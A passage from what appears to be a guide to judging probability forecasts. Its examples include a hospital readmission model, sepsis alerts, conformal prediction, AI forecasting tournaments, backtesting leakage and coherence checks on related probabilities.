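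Those test sets differed from the training set only in the proportions of the two classes, so the method's assumption was true by design. On the mix-only patients in the table, the procedure would push the estimated base rate to zero. A hospital that knows its true rate is 8% would notice the error, but one that doesn't know its rate could wrongly adjust a good model.

Until the hospital has checked the average, it has some reason, though a weak one, to start from 30%. A readmission risk is a prognosis, and van Amsterdam expects the mix of patients to differ between sites for prognoses. But he also notes that calibration can fail when sites differ in something the model leaves out, and aftercare is an obvious candidate.

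### When the relation itself has changed

A factor missing from the record can change how the record relates to the outcome. Suppose the model has no input for living alone, and fewer patients live alone at the hospital than where the model was developed. Patients with identical records would then have different average risks in the two places, even though living alone is equally risky in both. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes such changes as common in tabular data (rows of recorded facts, like most hospital records) for this reason.

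Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, collected cases where researchers looked for the cause of poor calibration. A model of delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in a multinational study, possibly because units admitted different kinds of patients and sedated them differently. A model of heart and metabolic disease built on data from 1989 to 2005 overestimated risk in a later group, more of whom took statins and blood-pressure drugs. A prostate cancer model used data from a trial that recorded family history for everyone. In ordinary clinical records, doctors may note family history only when a relative had an aggressive cancer, so the same entry may mean a higher risk.

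The most instructive case for the hospital is a pair of dementia models. In an older population, they underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, even after researchers refitted the intercept. Refitting the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. The base-rate correction does the same, so it would have failed too. A single multiplier can't fix the errors because factors such as weight and cholesterol related differently to dementia at different ages.

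Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that a hospital should find out why a model is miscalibrated before adjusting it. They imagine a cancer model that works at Hospital A but not at Hospital B, because the two grade tumours differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading method, adjusting the model to B's old records would make it worse even at B once the grading changes. This is a good argument against hurried permanent changes. It helps less with a patient who is being discharged today, and they accept that finding causes takes expertise and data that may not be available. A hospital with a year of its own outcomes and no explanation for the miscalibration should probably use the adjusted risks and recheck them whenever its practice changes.

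### One sepsis model at four health systems

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, the alert system described earlier, shows how much performance can vary between places. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using scores the model had produced in live use. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity in the table is the share of encounters without sepsis that stayed below that threshold.

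| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among encounters tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan's 13% follows from the other figures. Of 10,000 encounters there, 410 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 246. It also flags 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. So 246 of the 1,876 flagged encounters, or 13%, involve sepsis.

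The 13% applies only to the encounters that remained after the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. They left these patients out because Epic advises against using scores that early. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and the model's scores aren't reliable for those patients. Mistakenly using Michigan's overall incidence of 5.9% in the calculation would give about 18%, because that rate includes the patients left out.

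Differences in base rate don't explain the results in the table. If they were the only difference, AUROC and specificity would be the same at every site. Applying Michigan's sensitivity and specificity to MetroHealth's lower rate of sepsis would give a positive predictive value of about 6%, less than half of Michigan's. The actual figure was 20%, well above Michigan's. Wong and colleagues suggest that the mix of cases matters more. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two sites that were purely referral centres, whose patients tend to be more complicated. This pattern is plausible, but four sites are too few to confirm it.

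Scores don't transfer between hospitals either. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss some of the sepsis patients whom a threshold of 14 catches, and a threshold of 14 already misses 40% of patients with sepsis. Each site used a version of the model tuned on its own patients, so the study can't show how the general version would perform. Local tuning evidently did not make the sites alike. Live alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis label, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. However, sepsis rates at all four sites stayed close to their earlier levels.

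Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution test the model on its own patients. Swaminathan and colleagues think this is unrealistic because about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and a separate sepsis study at each would cost too much and take too long. The recommendation is right for large hospitals, which have enough patients to run their own tests and, given this table, little excuse not to. The objection is right for small hospitals, which would do better to use the results from the tested site they most resemble as a rough guide.

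### Checking subgroups

A model that is calibrated for a hospital as a whole can still be wrong about particular groups. Suppose that of 300 local patients with a stated risk of 30%, half are over 80 and come back 40% of the time, while the other half come back 20% of the time. The average is 30%, but the model underestimates the risk for the older half and overestimates it for the younger half. To find such errors, the reviewer has to compare stated risks with outcomes separately for each group that might differ, such as older patients, women, or people from one ethnic group or ward.

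Wong and colleagues checked this by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance followed each group's rate of sepsis, with no major departures. This is reassuring for the large groups but much less so for the small ones. MetroHealth had 103,818 encounters, but only 30 sepsis cases among Asian patients and 7 among patients whose race it recorded as "other".

Seven cases are too few to estimate a model's sensitivity reliably. If the model truly catches 60% of sepsis cases in a group, it still has a 29% chance of catching three or fewer of seven, which would look like a serious failure. If it truly catches only 30%, half as many as it should, it has a 13% chance of catching four or more and appearing to work well. Even with 30 cases, an observed sensitivity of 60% is compatible with a true sensitivity of roughly 42% to 78%.

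A large hospital can therefore have plenty of data overall and too little on the patients it has most reason to worry about. Checking more groups makes this worse, because combinations such as older Asian women are smaller still, and twenty independent checks at the usual 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even if the model performs equally well for every group. Pooling helps somewhat, since the four health systems together had 198 sepsis cases among Asian patients, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about seven percentage points. But each site had its own tuned model, so a pooled figure could hide a failure at one of them. For a small group, "no difference found" usually means that there was too little data to detect one, and a reviewer should record it that way.

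### Patients unlike those in the training data

Sometimes a model has no basis for a prediction about a particular patient. If the vendor lists the lowest and highest value of each input in its training data, the hospital can flag anyone outside those limits. This takes little effort and catches gross errors, such as a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms, if the value falls outside the range. It misses unusual combinations. The training data may include many 25-year-olds and many patients with dementia, but no 25-year-old with dementia.

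Researchers have developed detectors that give each case a novelty score based on all its inputs together. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested 24 of them on two public collections of intensive-care records. They measured each detector's AUROC, which here is the probability that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one.

The best detectors identified patients from the other collection almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.998. When the familiar patients were all over 70 and the unfamiliar ones were younger, the best AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.57, close to chance. The researchers point out that the two age groups may overlap a great deal, which would leave less to detect. But overlap doesn't explain why the best detectors reached only 0.84 and 0.78 when the researchers multiplied one of a patient's values by ten, as a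 misplaced decimal point would.

Detectors based on the model's own confidence could do far worse than chance. With one type of neural network, a standard confidence-based detector had an AUROC of 0.13 on patients from the other collection, meaning the model was usually more confident about unfamiliar patients than familiar ones. A predicted risk of 1% or 99% is therefore not good evidence that a patient resembles those the model was trained on. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) had already found that almost all methods of estimating uncertainty failed to identify unfamiliar patients convincingly.

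Better detectors may not fully solve this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common methods mistake a model's uncertainty, or a case's distance from the average, for unfamiliarity. A model can be unsure about an ordinary patient whose case is finely balanced, and a patient can be far from the average of the training data and still belong to it. Reviewers may also be unable to see the differences that matter. In *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting cancer survival from CT images, changes in scanner settings noticeably reduced accuracy, and widely used detectors could miss these changes.

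A simpler limitation in the readmission case is that all these methods use only the inputs. The patient's age, diagnoses and past admissions could be typical of the vendor's data, and her risk could still be 13% instead of 30% because of something outside her record. A novelty alert is a good reason to review a case by hand, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the number is right.

### If the vendor won't describe its training population

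Without the training base rate, the hospital can't apply the correction directly, but it can work out how much the missing figure matters. With a local rate of 8%, a stated 30% falls to 25% if the training rate was 10%, to 17% if it was 15%, and to 8% if it was 30%. It drops below the 20% threshold once the training rate exceeds about 13%, so the hospital only needs to judge whether the vendor's patients were readmitted more often than that. It might be able to do so from published readmission rates for similar hospitals. This still assumes that the outcome groups look the same. The average stated risk among local patients is more useful, since the hospital can compare it with 8% without the vendor's help.

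The base rate alone is not enough. Moons and colleagues ask assessors whether the developers' inclusions and exclusions left a representative set of participants. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack whose developers built and externally tested it on clinical trial participants. It underestimated the risk in a community population because trial participants tend to be younger, more often male and less burdened with other illnesses. A community hospital would have learned very little from the fact that the model was "externally validated". If a vendor won't say whom it included, the hospital should assume that those patients differed from its own and rely on local outcomes.

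### One-off events

When an analyst gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting the year, there is no training population to check, but the reviewer can still compare the forecast with a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough that their record is informative. It is best to choose the class before looking at the forecast, because afterwards it is easy to find one that matches the forecast.

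Suppose the ministry finds 200 past ceasefires, of which 80 (40%) lasted a year. Peacekeepers monitored 50 of them, and 30 of those (60%) lasted. Only six of the monitored ceasefires were in the same region as the present one, and two of those (33%) lasted. The present ceasefire belongs to all three groups, so whether these invented figures support or contradict the analyst depends on which group the ministry uses.

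One argument for using the narrowest class is that its members are most like the case at hand, but narrow classes are small. If the true chance were 60%, two or fewer of six ceasefires would last about 18% of the time, so the 33% is very weak evidence against the analyst. The argument for the broad class is that its rate is stable and leaves less room for picking a convenient answer, but that rate doesn't account for the peacekeepers, who may be the reason this ceasefire has a chance. More data would fix the small numbers but wouldn't end the dispute, because the ministry could narrow the class by region, by the length of the war or by who signed. Each might give a different rate, and counting past cases doesn't show which of these features matters.

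The same dispute arises in medicine when researchers recommend adjusting a model to its "region" or "setting". Swaminathan and colleagues object that nobody has agreed what those words mean, and that patients in London probably differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. They want to define a population by whatever causes the model's errors rather than by where patients live. For the ceasefire, this means choosing features that there is reason to think affect whether the peace holds. That seems the best available rule, though people who disagree about what causes wars to restart will still disagree about which class to use.

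The reviewer can try several defensible classes and see whether the decision changes. If the ministry would send aid at any chance above 30%, all three classes support sending it, and the reviewer can put off choosing between them. If the threshold is 50%, the decision depends on the class, and the most useful question to ask the analyst is which past ceasefires she had in mind.

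## Can the stated uncertainty be believed?

A 30% risk already expresses uncertainty, because nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30 in 100 who are readmitted. But the 30% may also be wrong, and correcting it for the hospital's base rate gave 13%. More data reduces only this second uncertainty. If the hospital had followed a million patients with records like hers, it would know their readmission rate almost exactly but still couldn't say whether she would return.

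Statisticians call the chance of the outcome aleatoric uncertainty and the doubt about the probability epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric kind, which they often describe as irreducible, is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If the hospital learned that the patient lives alone, for example, her risk might rise from 30% to 45%.

### What an interval covers

Suppose the vendor also forecasts that if she comes back, she will stay six days, with a 90% interval of three to eleven days. About 90 of every 100 such intervals should contain the actual length of stay.

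An interval around a predicted probability describes how much the estimate might have differed if the model's developers had drawn another sample of the same size from the same population. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of CRASH, an online calculator for patients with brain injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 48% to 69%. The patient will either have that outcome or not, so one result can't show that the interval was wrong.

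The stated uncertainty does not allow for a badly defined outcome or for a population with a different base rate. The vendor could honestly attach an interval of 28% to 32% to the patient's 30%, and the right figure for this hospital could still be 13%.

Most models give no interval with their predictions. Riley and colleagues built two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from a random 500 of them. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% could not tell how little data the model was built from.

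Some statisticians oppose showing these intervals, partly because a probability already conveys uncertainty and a second layer may confuse patients. Their objection is reasonable when the decision can't wait. A hospital that accepts the 30% as its best estimate would send the nurse today whether the interval was 28% to 32% or 12% to 55%. The interval matters more for deciding whether to gather more information first. Very occasionally, accounting for the uncertainty also changes the estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation put his risk at 5.1%, but the average of the risks the data supported was 4.7%, which would mean no biopsy.

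### Checking probabilities against outcomes

A calibration table compares predicted with actual outcomes at each level of risk. We return to the earlier 10,000 discharges, assuming that the hospital made no visits and differs from the vendor's clients only in its base rate.

| Stated risk | Patients | Readmissions predicted | Actual readmissions | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,450 | 645 | 240 | 4% |
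| 30% | 2,775 | 833 | 360 | 13% |
| 50% | 775 | 388 | 200 | 26% |

The predictions are far too high in every row. The hospital can also use the table to put an interval around a prediction that came without one. Of the 2,775 patients with a stated risk of 30%, 360 were readmitted, so the true rate for such patients is probably between 12% and 14%. Riley and colleagues apply the same method to a model of breast cancer recurrence. Among women with an estimated risk of 20%, the interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%, so the model probably underestimated their risk. However, such an interval describes everyone with the same score, and those people can have very different records.

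The Brier score summarises the whole record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A stated 30% scores 0.49 if the patient comes back and 0.09 if she doesn't. A source gets its best expected score by stating its actual estimate. If the true risk is 13%, a stated 13% scores 0.113 on average and a stated 30% scores 0.142.

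A Brier score means little without a comparison, and the natural comparison is a forecast that gives every patient the base rate. For the 10,000 discharges above, the vendor's model scores 0.084. Giving every patient 8% scores 0.074, so the hospital would get better probabilities by ignoring the model. After the base-rate correction, the model scores 0.069 and beats the constant forecast. If only the mix of patients differed between the two places, the model would score 0.066 and need no correction.

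A model's Brier score should be compared with the base-rate forecast's score for the same patients. For the vendor's own patients, the model was perfectly calibrated and scored 0.142, while the base-rate forecast scored 0.160. The 0.142 looks much worse than 0.084, but Brier scores tend to be lower where the outcome is rarer. A buyer therefore shouldn't compare scores from two populations or judge a model by a low score in a brochure.

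Intervals around quantities are easier to test, because the reviewer only has to count how many contain the true figure. Suppose the hospital checks 100 length-of-stay forecasts with 90% intervals and finds that 78 contain it. If the 90% were right, the expected number would be 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The result is four standard deviations short, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance about once in 3,000 such checks. With only 20 intervals, 16 or fewer would contain the true figure 13% of the time even if the 90% were right, so a similar hit rate would be very weak evidence against the source.

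Intervals can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. An interval of zero to 200 days, for example, would cover almost every stay. The reviewer should also check how wide the intervals are and whether the stays that fall outside them are mostly longer or mostly shorter.

### How many outcomes are needed?

The hospital can learn very little from one outcome. If the patient comes back, that favours 30% over 13% by a factor of 0.30/0.13, or 2.3, so a reviewer who had thought the two figures equally likely should now give the 30% a 70% chance of being right. If she stays at home, that favours 13% by a factor of 0.87/0.70, or 1.2. Staff will remember a return that the model seemed to predict, but it is weak evidence that the model's probabilities are right.

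Fifty outcomes are usually enough to tell a 30% risk from a 13% risk. Among 50 patients with a stated risk of 30%, the hospital should expect about 15 readmissions if the model is right and 6 or 7 if the true risk is 13%. If the hospital accepts the 30% figure whenever it counts 11 or more readmissions, it will reject a correct figure about 8% of the time and accept the figure about 5% of the time when the true risk is 13%. A count of 15 favours 30% by about 140 to 1, a count of 7 favours 13% by about 33 to 1, and a count of 10 doesn't clearly favour either.

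The hospital might need 180 discharges to collect 50 such patients if only the base rate differs, or more than 800 if only the mix differs. It would then have to wait 30 days for the last outcomes. If these patients also got visits that cut their risk by a fifth, 12 would be readmitted instead of 15, even if the 30% prediction were correct. The hospital would need about 700 patients to distinguish 30% from 25% equally well, but it may not need to, because both figures are above its 20% threshold.

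These calculations treat outcomes as independent, but the outcomes of public events are often related. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a coin toss and has to answer many questions about politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick one winner and answer every question as though that result were certain. Half the time, this would produce an excellent record. Because the answers depend on the same election, 50 such forecasts provide closer to one independent outcome than 50.

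### Why equally good models can disagree about one person

A good overall record doesn't establish a particular patient's risk. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured how much individual risk predictions depend on the sample of patients that developers happened to have. They used bootstrapping on the same heart attack data, which meant drawing a new sample of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats, then rebuilding the model in the same way and predicting every original patient's risk again. They did this 500 times for the full data and compared each person's predictions.

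For someone with an original risk of 20%, rebuilt models gave predictions between 15% and 25% when they used all 40,830 patients, but from about 0% to 80% when they used 500. The AUROC did not reflect this instability. It was 0.82 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one, and 95% of the small rebuilt models had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.82. The AUROC averages over all pairs of patients, so it can stay almost unchanged when individual predictions change a lot.

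Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models of about equal accuracy give the same person different predictions. Chance in the sample is only one cause. Suppose that in another population of 400 patients, 100 in each cell below, these shares come back:

| | Many past admissions | Few past admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 45% | 15% |
| Younger | 15% | 5% |

One model uses only age and predicts 30% for older patients and 10% for younger ones. Another uses only past admissions and predicts 30% for patients with many and 10% for those with few. Both are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUROC and Brier score. But an older patient with few admissions gets 30% from the age model and 10% from the admissions model, so the choice of model decides whether she gets a visit. Only a record that separates patients by both features would show that 15% is the better figure.

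*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that models meeting a common standard of performance still disagreed about individual cases. Predictions varied more between neural networks than between logistic regressions, and some of the variation came solely from the random numbers used to start training. Decisions changed mostly in cases where the prediction was near the threshold.

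*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* tested how deliberate modelling choices affect predictions of heart disease risk in English primary care. Depending on the model, 3.8 million patients in England could be wrongly classified as needing statins, and the usual measures of overall performance didn't detect this instability. Most of that figure depended on whether the model accounted for the change in heart disease rates over time. A model that ignores a real trend is arguably worse than one that includes it, so the 3.8 million probably overstates how much equally defensible models disagree.

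The hospital can't rebuild the vendor's model, but it can ask how many readmissions and inputs went into it. For the heart attack model, Riley and colleagues calculated that at least about seven deaths were needed per estimated input effect. The small sample had about four, and the full data had about 356. The hospital could also run its patients through a rival model. If the rival's estimate for this patient is 12%, her estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of model, even if both vendors have excellent records.

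### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to put intervals with a coverage guarantee around forecasts from any source, including one whose workings are secret. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set out a simple version called split conformal prediction. The hospital could apply it to the vendor's length-of-stay forecasts as follows:

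1. Take 99 past patients whom the vendor did not use to build the model.
2. For each one, calculate the error, meaning the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual stay.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the error in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 3.5 days.
4. Give each new patient an interval of 3.5 days either side of the forecast. For a forecast of six days, that is 2.5 to 9.5 days.

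The method assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that any order of the 100 patients was equally likely. Her error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, the interval contains her true stay. This holds even if the model is poor, though its larger errors make the intervals wider.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. If the vendor chose the 3.5 days using its own clients' patients, the guarantee may not hold at a hospital whose patients or discharge practices differ. The hospital can largely avoid this problem by using its own recent patients, since it needs only their forecasts and actual stays, but a change in practice would still break the guarantee. The 90% is an average over the samples of 99 patients that the hospital might have drawn, and the coverage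 from any one sample will typically be about three percentage points higher or lower.

The guarantee is also only an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that intervals with 95% coverage overall could have 0% coverage for patients under 25. If those patients make up 4% of the total and the intervals cover 99% of everybody else, overall coverage is still 95%. The same problem can arise when the method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of an interval. At a hospital with an 8% readmission rate, giving every patient the set "will not come back" is right for 92% of them, which meets a 90% guarantee but is wrong about every patient who returns.

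It would be better to guarantee 90% coverage for each patient, whatever her record. Barber and colleagues explain that without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee this only by making its intervals infinitely long on average for almost every patient whose exact record is effectively unique. No past patient shares such a patient's exact age, weight and test results, so without assumptions, nothing rules out that patients exactly like her behave differently from similar ones.

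A weaker promise would be 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. The hospital could achieve this by using 99.5% intervals for everybody, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%, of its members. But 99.5% intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the promise has to hold for every possible group. The hospital could get more useful intervals by naming the groups in advance. This seems the practical choice because the hospital can then check coverage for, say, patients over 80 and surgical patients, although coverage in a group still gives no certainty about one person.

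### Probabilities from language models

A probability that a language model states, such as "30%", may not match the probabilities it uses internally to choose words. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites earlier work that found the two often differ. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, reports that studies have often found these models systematically overconfident, and that further training by reinforcement learning can worsen their calibration.

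ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and scored the confidence each model stated. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. These tests measure confidence in answers, though, and a system that is overconfident about geometry puzzles could still forecast elections well. For forecasts, it is better to look at records on events that had not yet happened.

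### AI forecasters in live tournaments

The most careful comparison with people comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. In spring 2026 it had ten professional forecasters answer 99 questions that AI systems ("bots") were also answering, and hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, which reduces the effect of luck, and combined each side's answers, mostly by taking the median. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results as a head-to-head score, where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03.

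*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −0.26 in the summer round. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. The bots have clearly improved, but the results don't prove that the two sides are now equal, since the spring interval allows for a modest advantage either way. The results also apply only to the best bots, as a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

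Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in an open Metaculus competition that ended in September 2026. This doesn't contradict the other results, because hundreds of people of varying skill can enter that competition.

A more disputed comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions about the future. It includes forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not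 So Fast* objects to using the 2024 predictions as the baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the institute says the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. In a pseudonymous critique, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number tested, none had beaten it, and neither had the superforecasters' median. Equal scores on these questions may therefore show only that the systems and the superforecasters both stayed close to the market price. That would not help a ministry that needs a forecast about a ceasefire with no prediction market.

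All these results rank forecasters against one another, but a reviewer needs to know whether events given 60% happen about 60% of the time. A system could match the professionals while both were overconfident. According to its maker, the bot that won the spring tournament also ran several news searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, so its record is little evidence of how well a chatbot would do without those steps. The type of question matters too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A ministry asking what will happen if it sends aid would want a record on conditional questions.

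### Tests on past questions

Questions about future events can take months to resolve, so developers often test AI forecasters on events that have already happened, which is called backtesting. The system is supposed to answer as though it were still, say, January 2024, but information about the outcome can leak into the test in several ways.

The choice of questions can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues describe a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the question already has an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another.

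Searches also leak later information. Many systems look for news published before the supposed date of the prediction, but web pages change without a new publication date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to before 2020, the first result was misdated and revealed later information. Another result was about the mechanics of the Electoral College, which had little connection with that date until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

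The model may also be recalling the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The Hindustan Times article describes developers "wiping" a bot's memory by giving it only old data. That controls what the bot reads during the test but doesn't remove what the underlying model learned in training.

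Even a faint memory of the outcomes can make a model's past forecasts score better than they should. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as a pull from the leak-free forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose the leak-free forecast gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting the year, and it does last. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.4², or 0.16. If a vague memory pulls the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.2², or 0.04. Half the pull therefore gives three-quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would give. In general, a pull of size *w* removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the leak-free score, so even a pull of 0.3 removes 51%.

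The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this can't distinguish leakage from legitimate knowledge, because models know more about the period near the cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the cutoff, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers. Four of them still did better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern that would count as leakage under the usual check. Zhang and Stadie also prove that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage.

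They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. With these methods they found one clear sign of leakage, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged. So a good backtest has some value, but a reviewer who can choose should give much more weight to forecasts recorded before the outcome. Paleka and colleagues suggest using the model's release date as the safe limit, because stated training cutoffs aren't reliable.

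### Rare and distant events

For rare events, even an honestly kept record may contain almost no information. Suppose a source gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none happens. If the 1% was right, that result had a 37% chance. If the true risk was ten times smaller, it had a 90% chance. The record favours the smaller figure by a factor of only 2.5, which is about as much evidence as the hospital gets from one readmission. With 1,000 events, the expected counts would be ten and one, which are easy to tell apart, but few organisations have records of 1,000 comparable cases of anything rare.

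The Brier score doesn't help much for rare events. If the true risk is 1%, a source that correctly states 1% scores 0.0099 on average, and one that always states 0% scores 0.0100. These scores would look identical in most reports, though a forecast of 0% would never prompt anyone to prepare.

Forecasts of distant events can't be checked against outcomes in time to be useful. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the superforecasters and experts did about equally well. This gives no strong reason to trust either group more on the distant questions, and skill over three years may not carry over to them. AI forecasting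 records have a similar gap. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Without outcomes, a reviewer can still ask the source related questions and check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

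## What can be learned by asking the same source related questions?

Suppose the analyst who gives the ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting the year also gives it a 55% chance of breaking down within the year. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong. The ministry can know this without waiting a year for the outcome, but it can't tell which one is wrong, and both may be.

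Asking a source related questions is a coherence check, which tests whether its answers can all be right together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for AI systems whose answers nobody can yet grade. The checks work best on sources that will answer many questions, such as analysts and language models. The readmission model answers only one kind of question, but if the vendor also sold a seven-day score, the hospital could check that no patient's seven-day risk exceeded her 30-day risk.

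### Five rules for related probabilities

The examples below use invented figures for the ceasefire.

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't add up to 100%. | If the ceasefire has a 60% chance of lasting the year, it has a 40% chance of breaking down. |
| Paraphrase | The same event in different words gets the same probability. | "Will it last until 31 December?" and "Will the year end without a breakdown?" both get 60%. |
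| Consequence | If one event guarantees another, the other is at least as likely. | A ceasefire that lasts the year also lasts six months, so six months gets at least 60%. |
| Conjunction | Two events together are no more likely than the less likely one, and no less likely than the sum of their chances minus 100%. | If elections have a 70% chance, the chance of a lasting ceasefire and elections is between 30% and 60%. |
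| Conditional probability | The chance of both events is the chance of one times the chance of the other if the first happens. | If elections have a 75% chance when the ceasefire lasts, the chance of both is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%. |

Some rules are much easier to satisfy than others. For the ceasefire and the elections, any answer from 30% to 60% satisfies the conjunction rule, but only 45% satisfies the conditional rule.

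The ministry should check that its questions are related in the way it thinks before concluding that the analyst has contradicted herself. If she counts a single border clash as a breakdown but thinks the ceasefire could survive one, her 60% chance that the ceasefire lasts and her 55% chance of a breakdown could both be right. Even a real contradiction may not affect the decision to send aid. Her 55% would imply a 45% chance that the ceasefire lasts, so the ministry needs to ask which figure she stands by only if its threshold for sending aid lies between 45% and 60%.

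### Incoherence as a trader's profit

Few sources are perfectly coherent, so a reviewer needs a way to tell a small mismatch from a serious one. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat the probabilities as prices and measure a mismatch by the profit a trader could guarantee. Suppose a source gives an event a 0.5 chance of happening and a 0.6 chance of not happening. At those prices, a trader could sell one ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and another that pays 1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect 1.10 and pay out 1 whatever happened, for a guaranteed profit of 0.10.

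If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever and the profit would have no limit. The researchers therefore assume a market maker who changes the prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *a* to *b* earns ln *b* − ln *a* if it happens, and ln(1 − *b*) − ln(1 − *a*) if it doesn't. For the negation rule, let *p* be the stated chance that the event happens and *q* the stated chance that it doesn't. The largest profit the trader can guarantee is:

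profit = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

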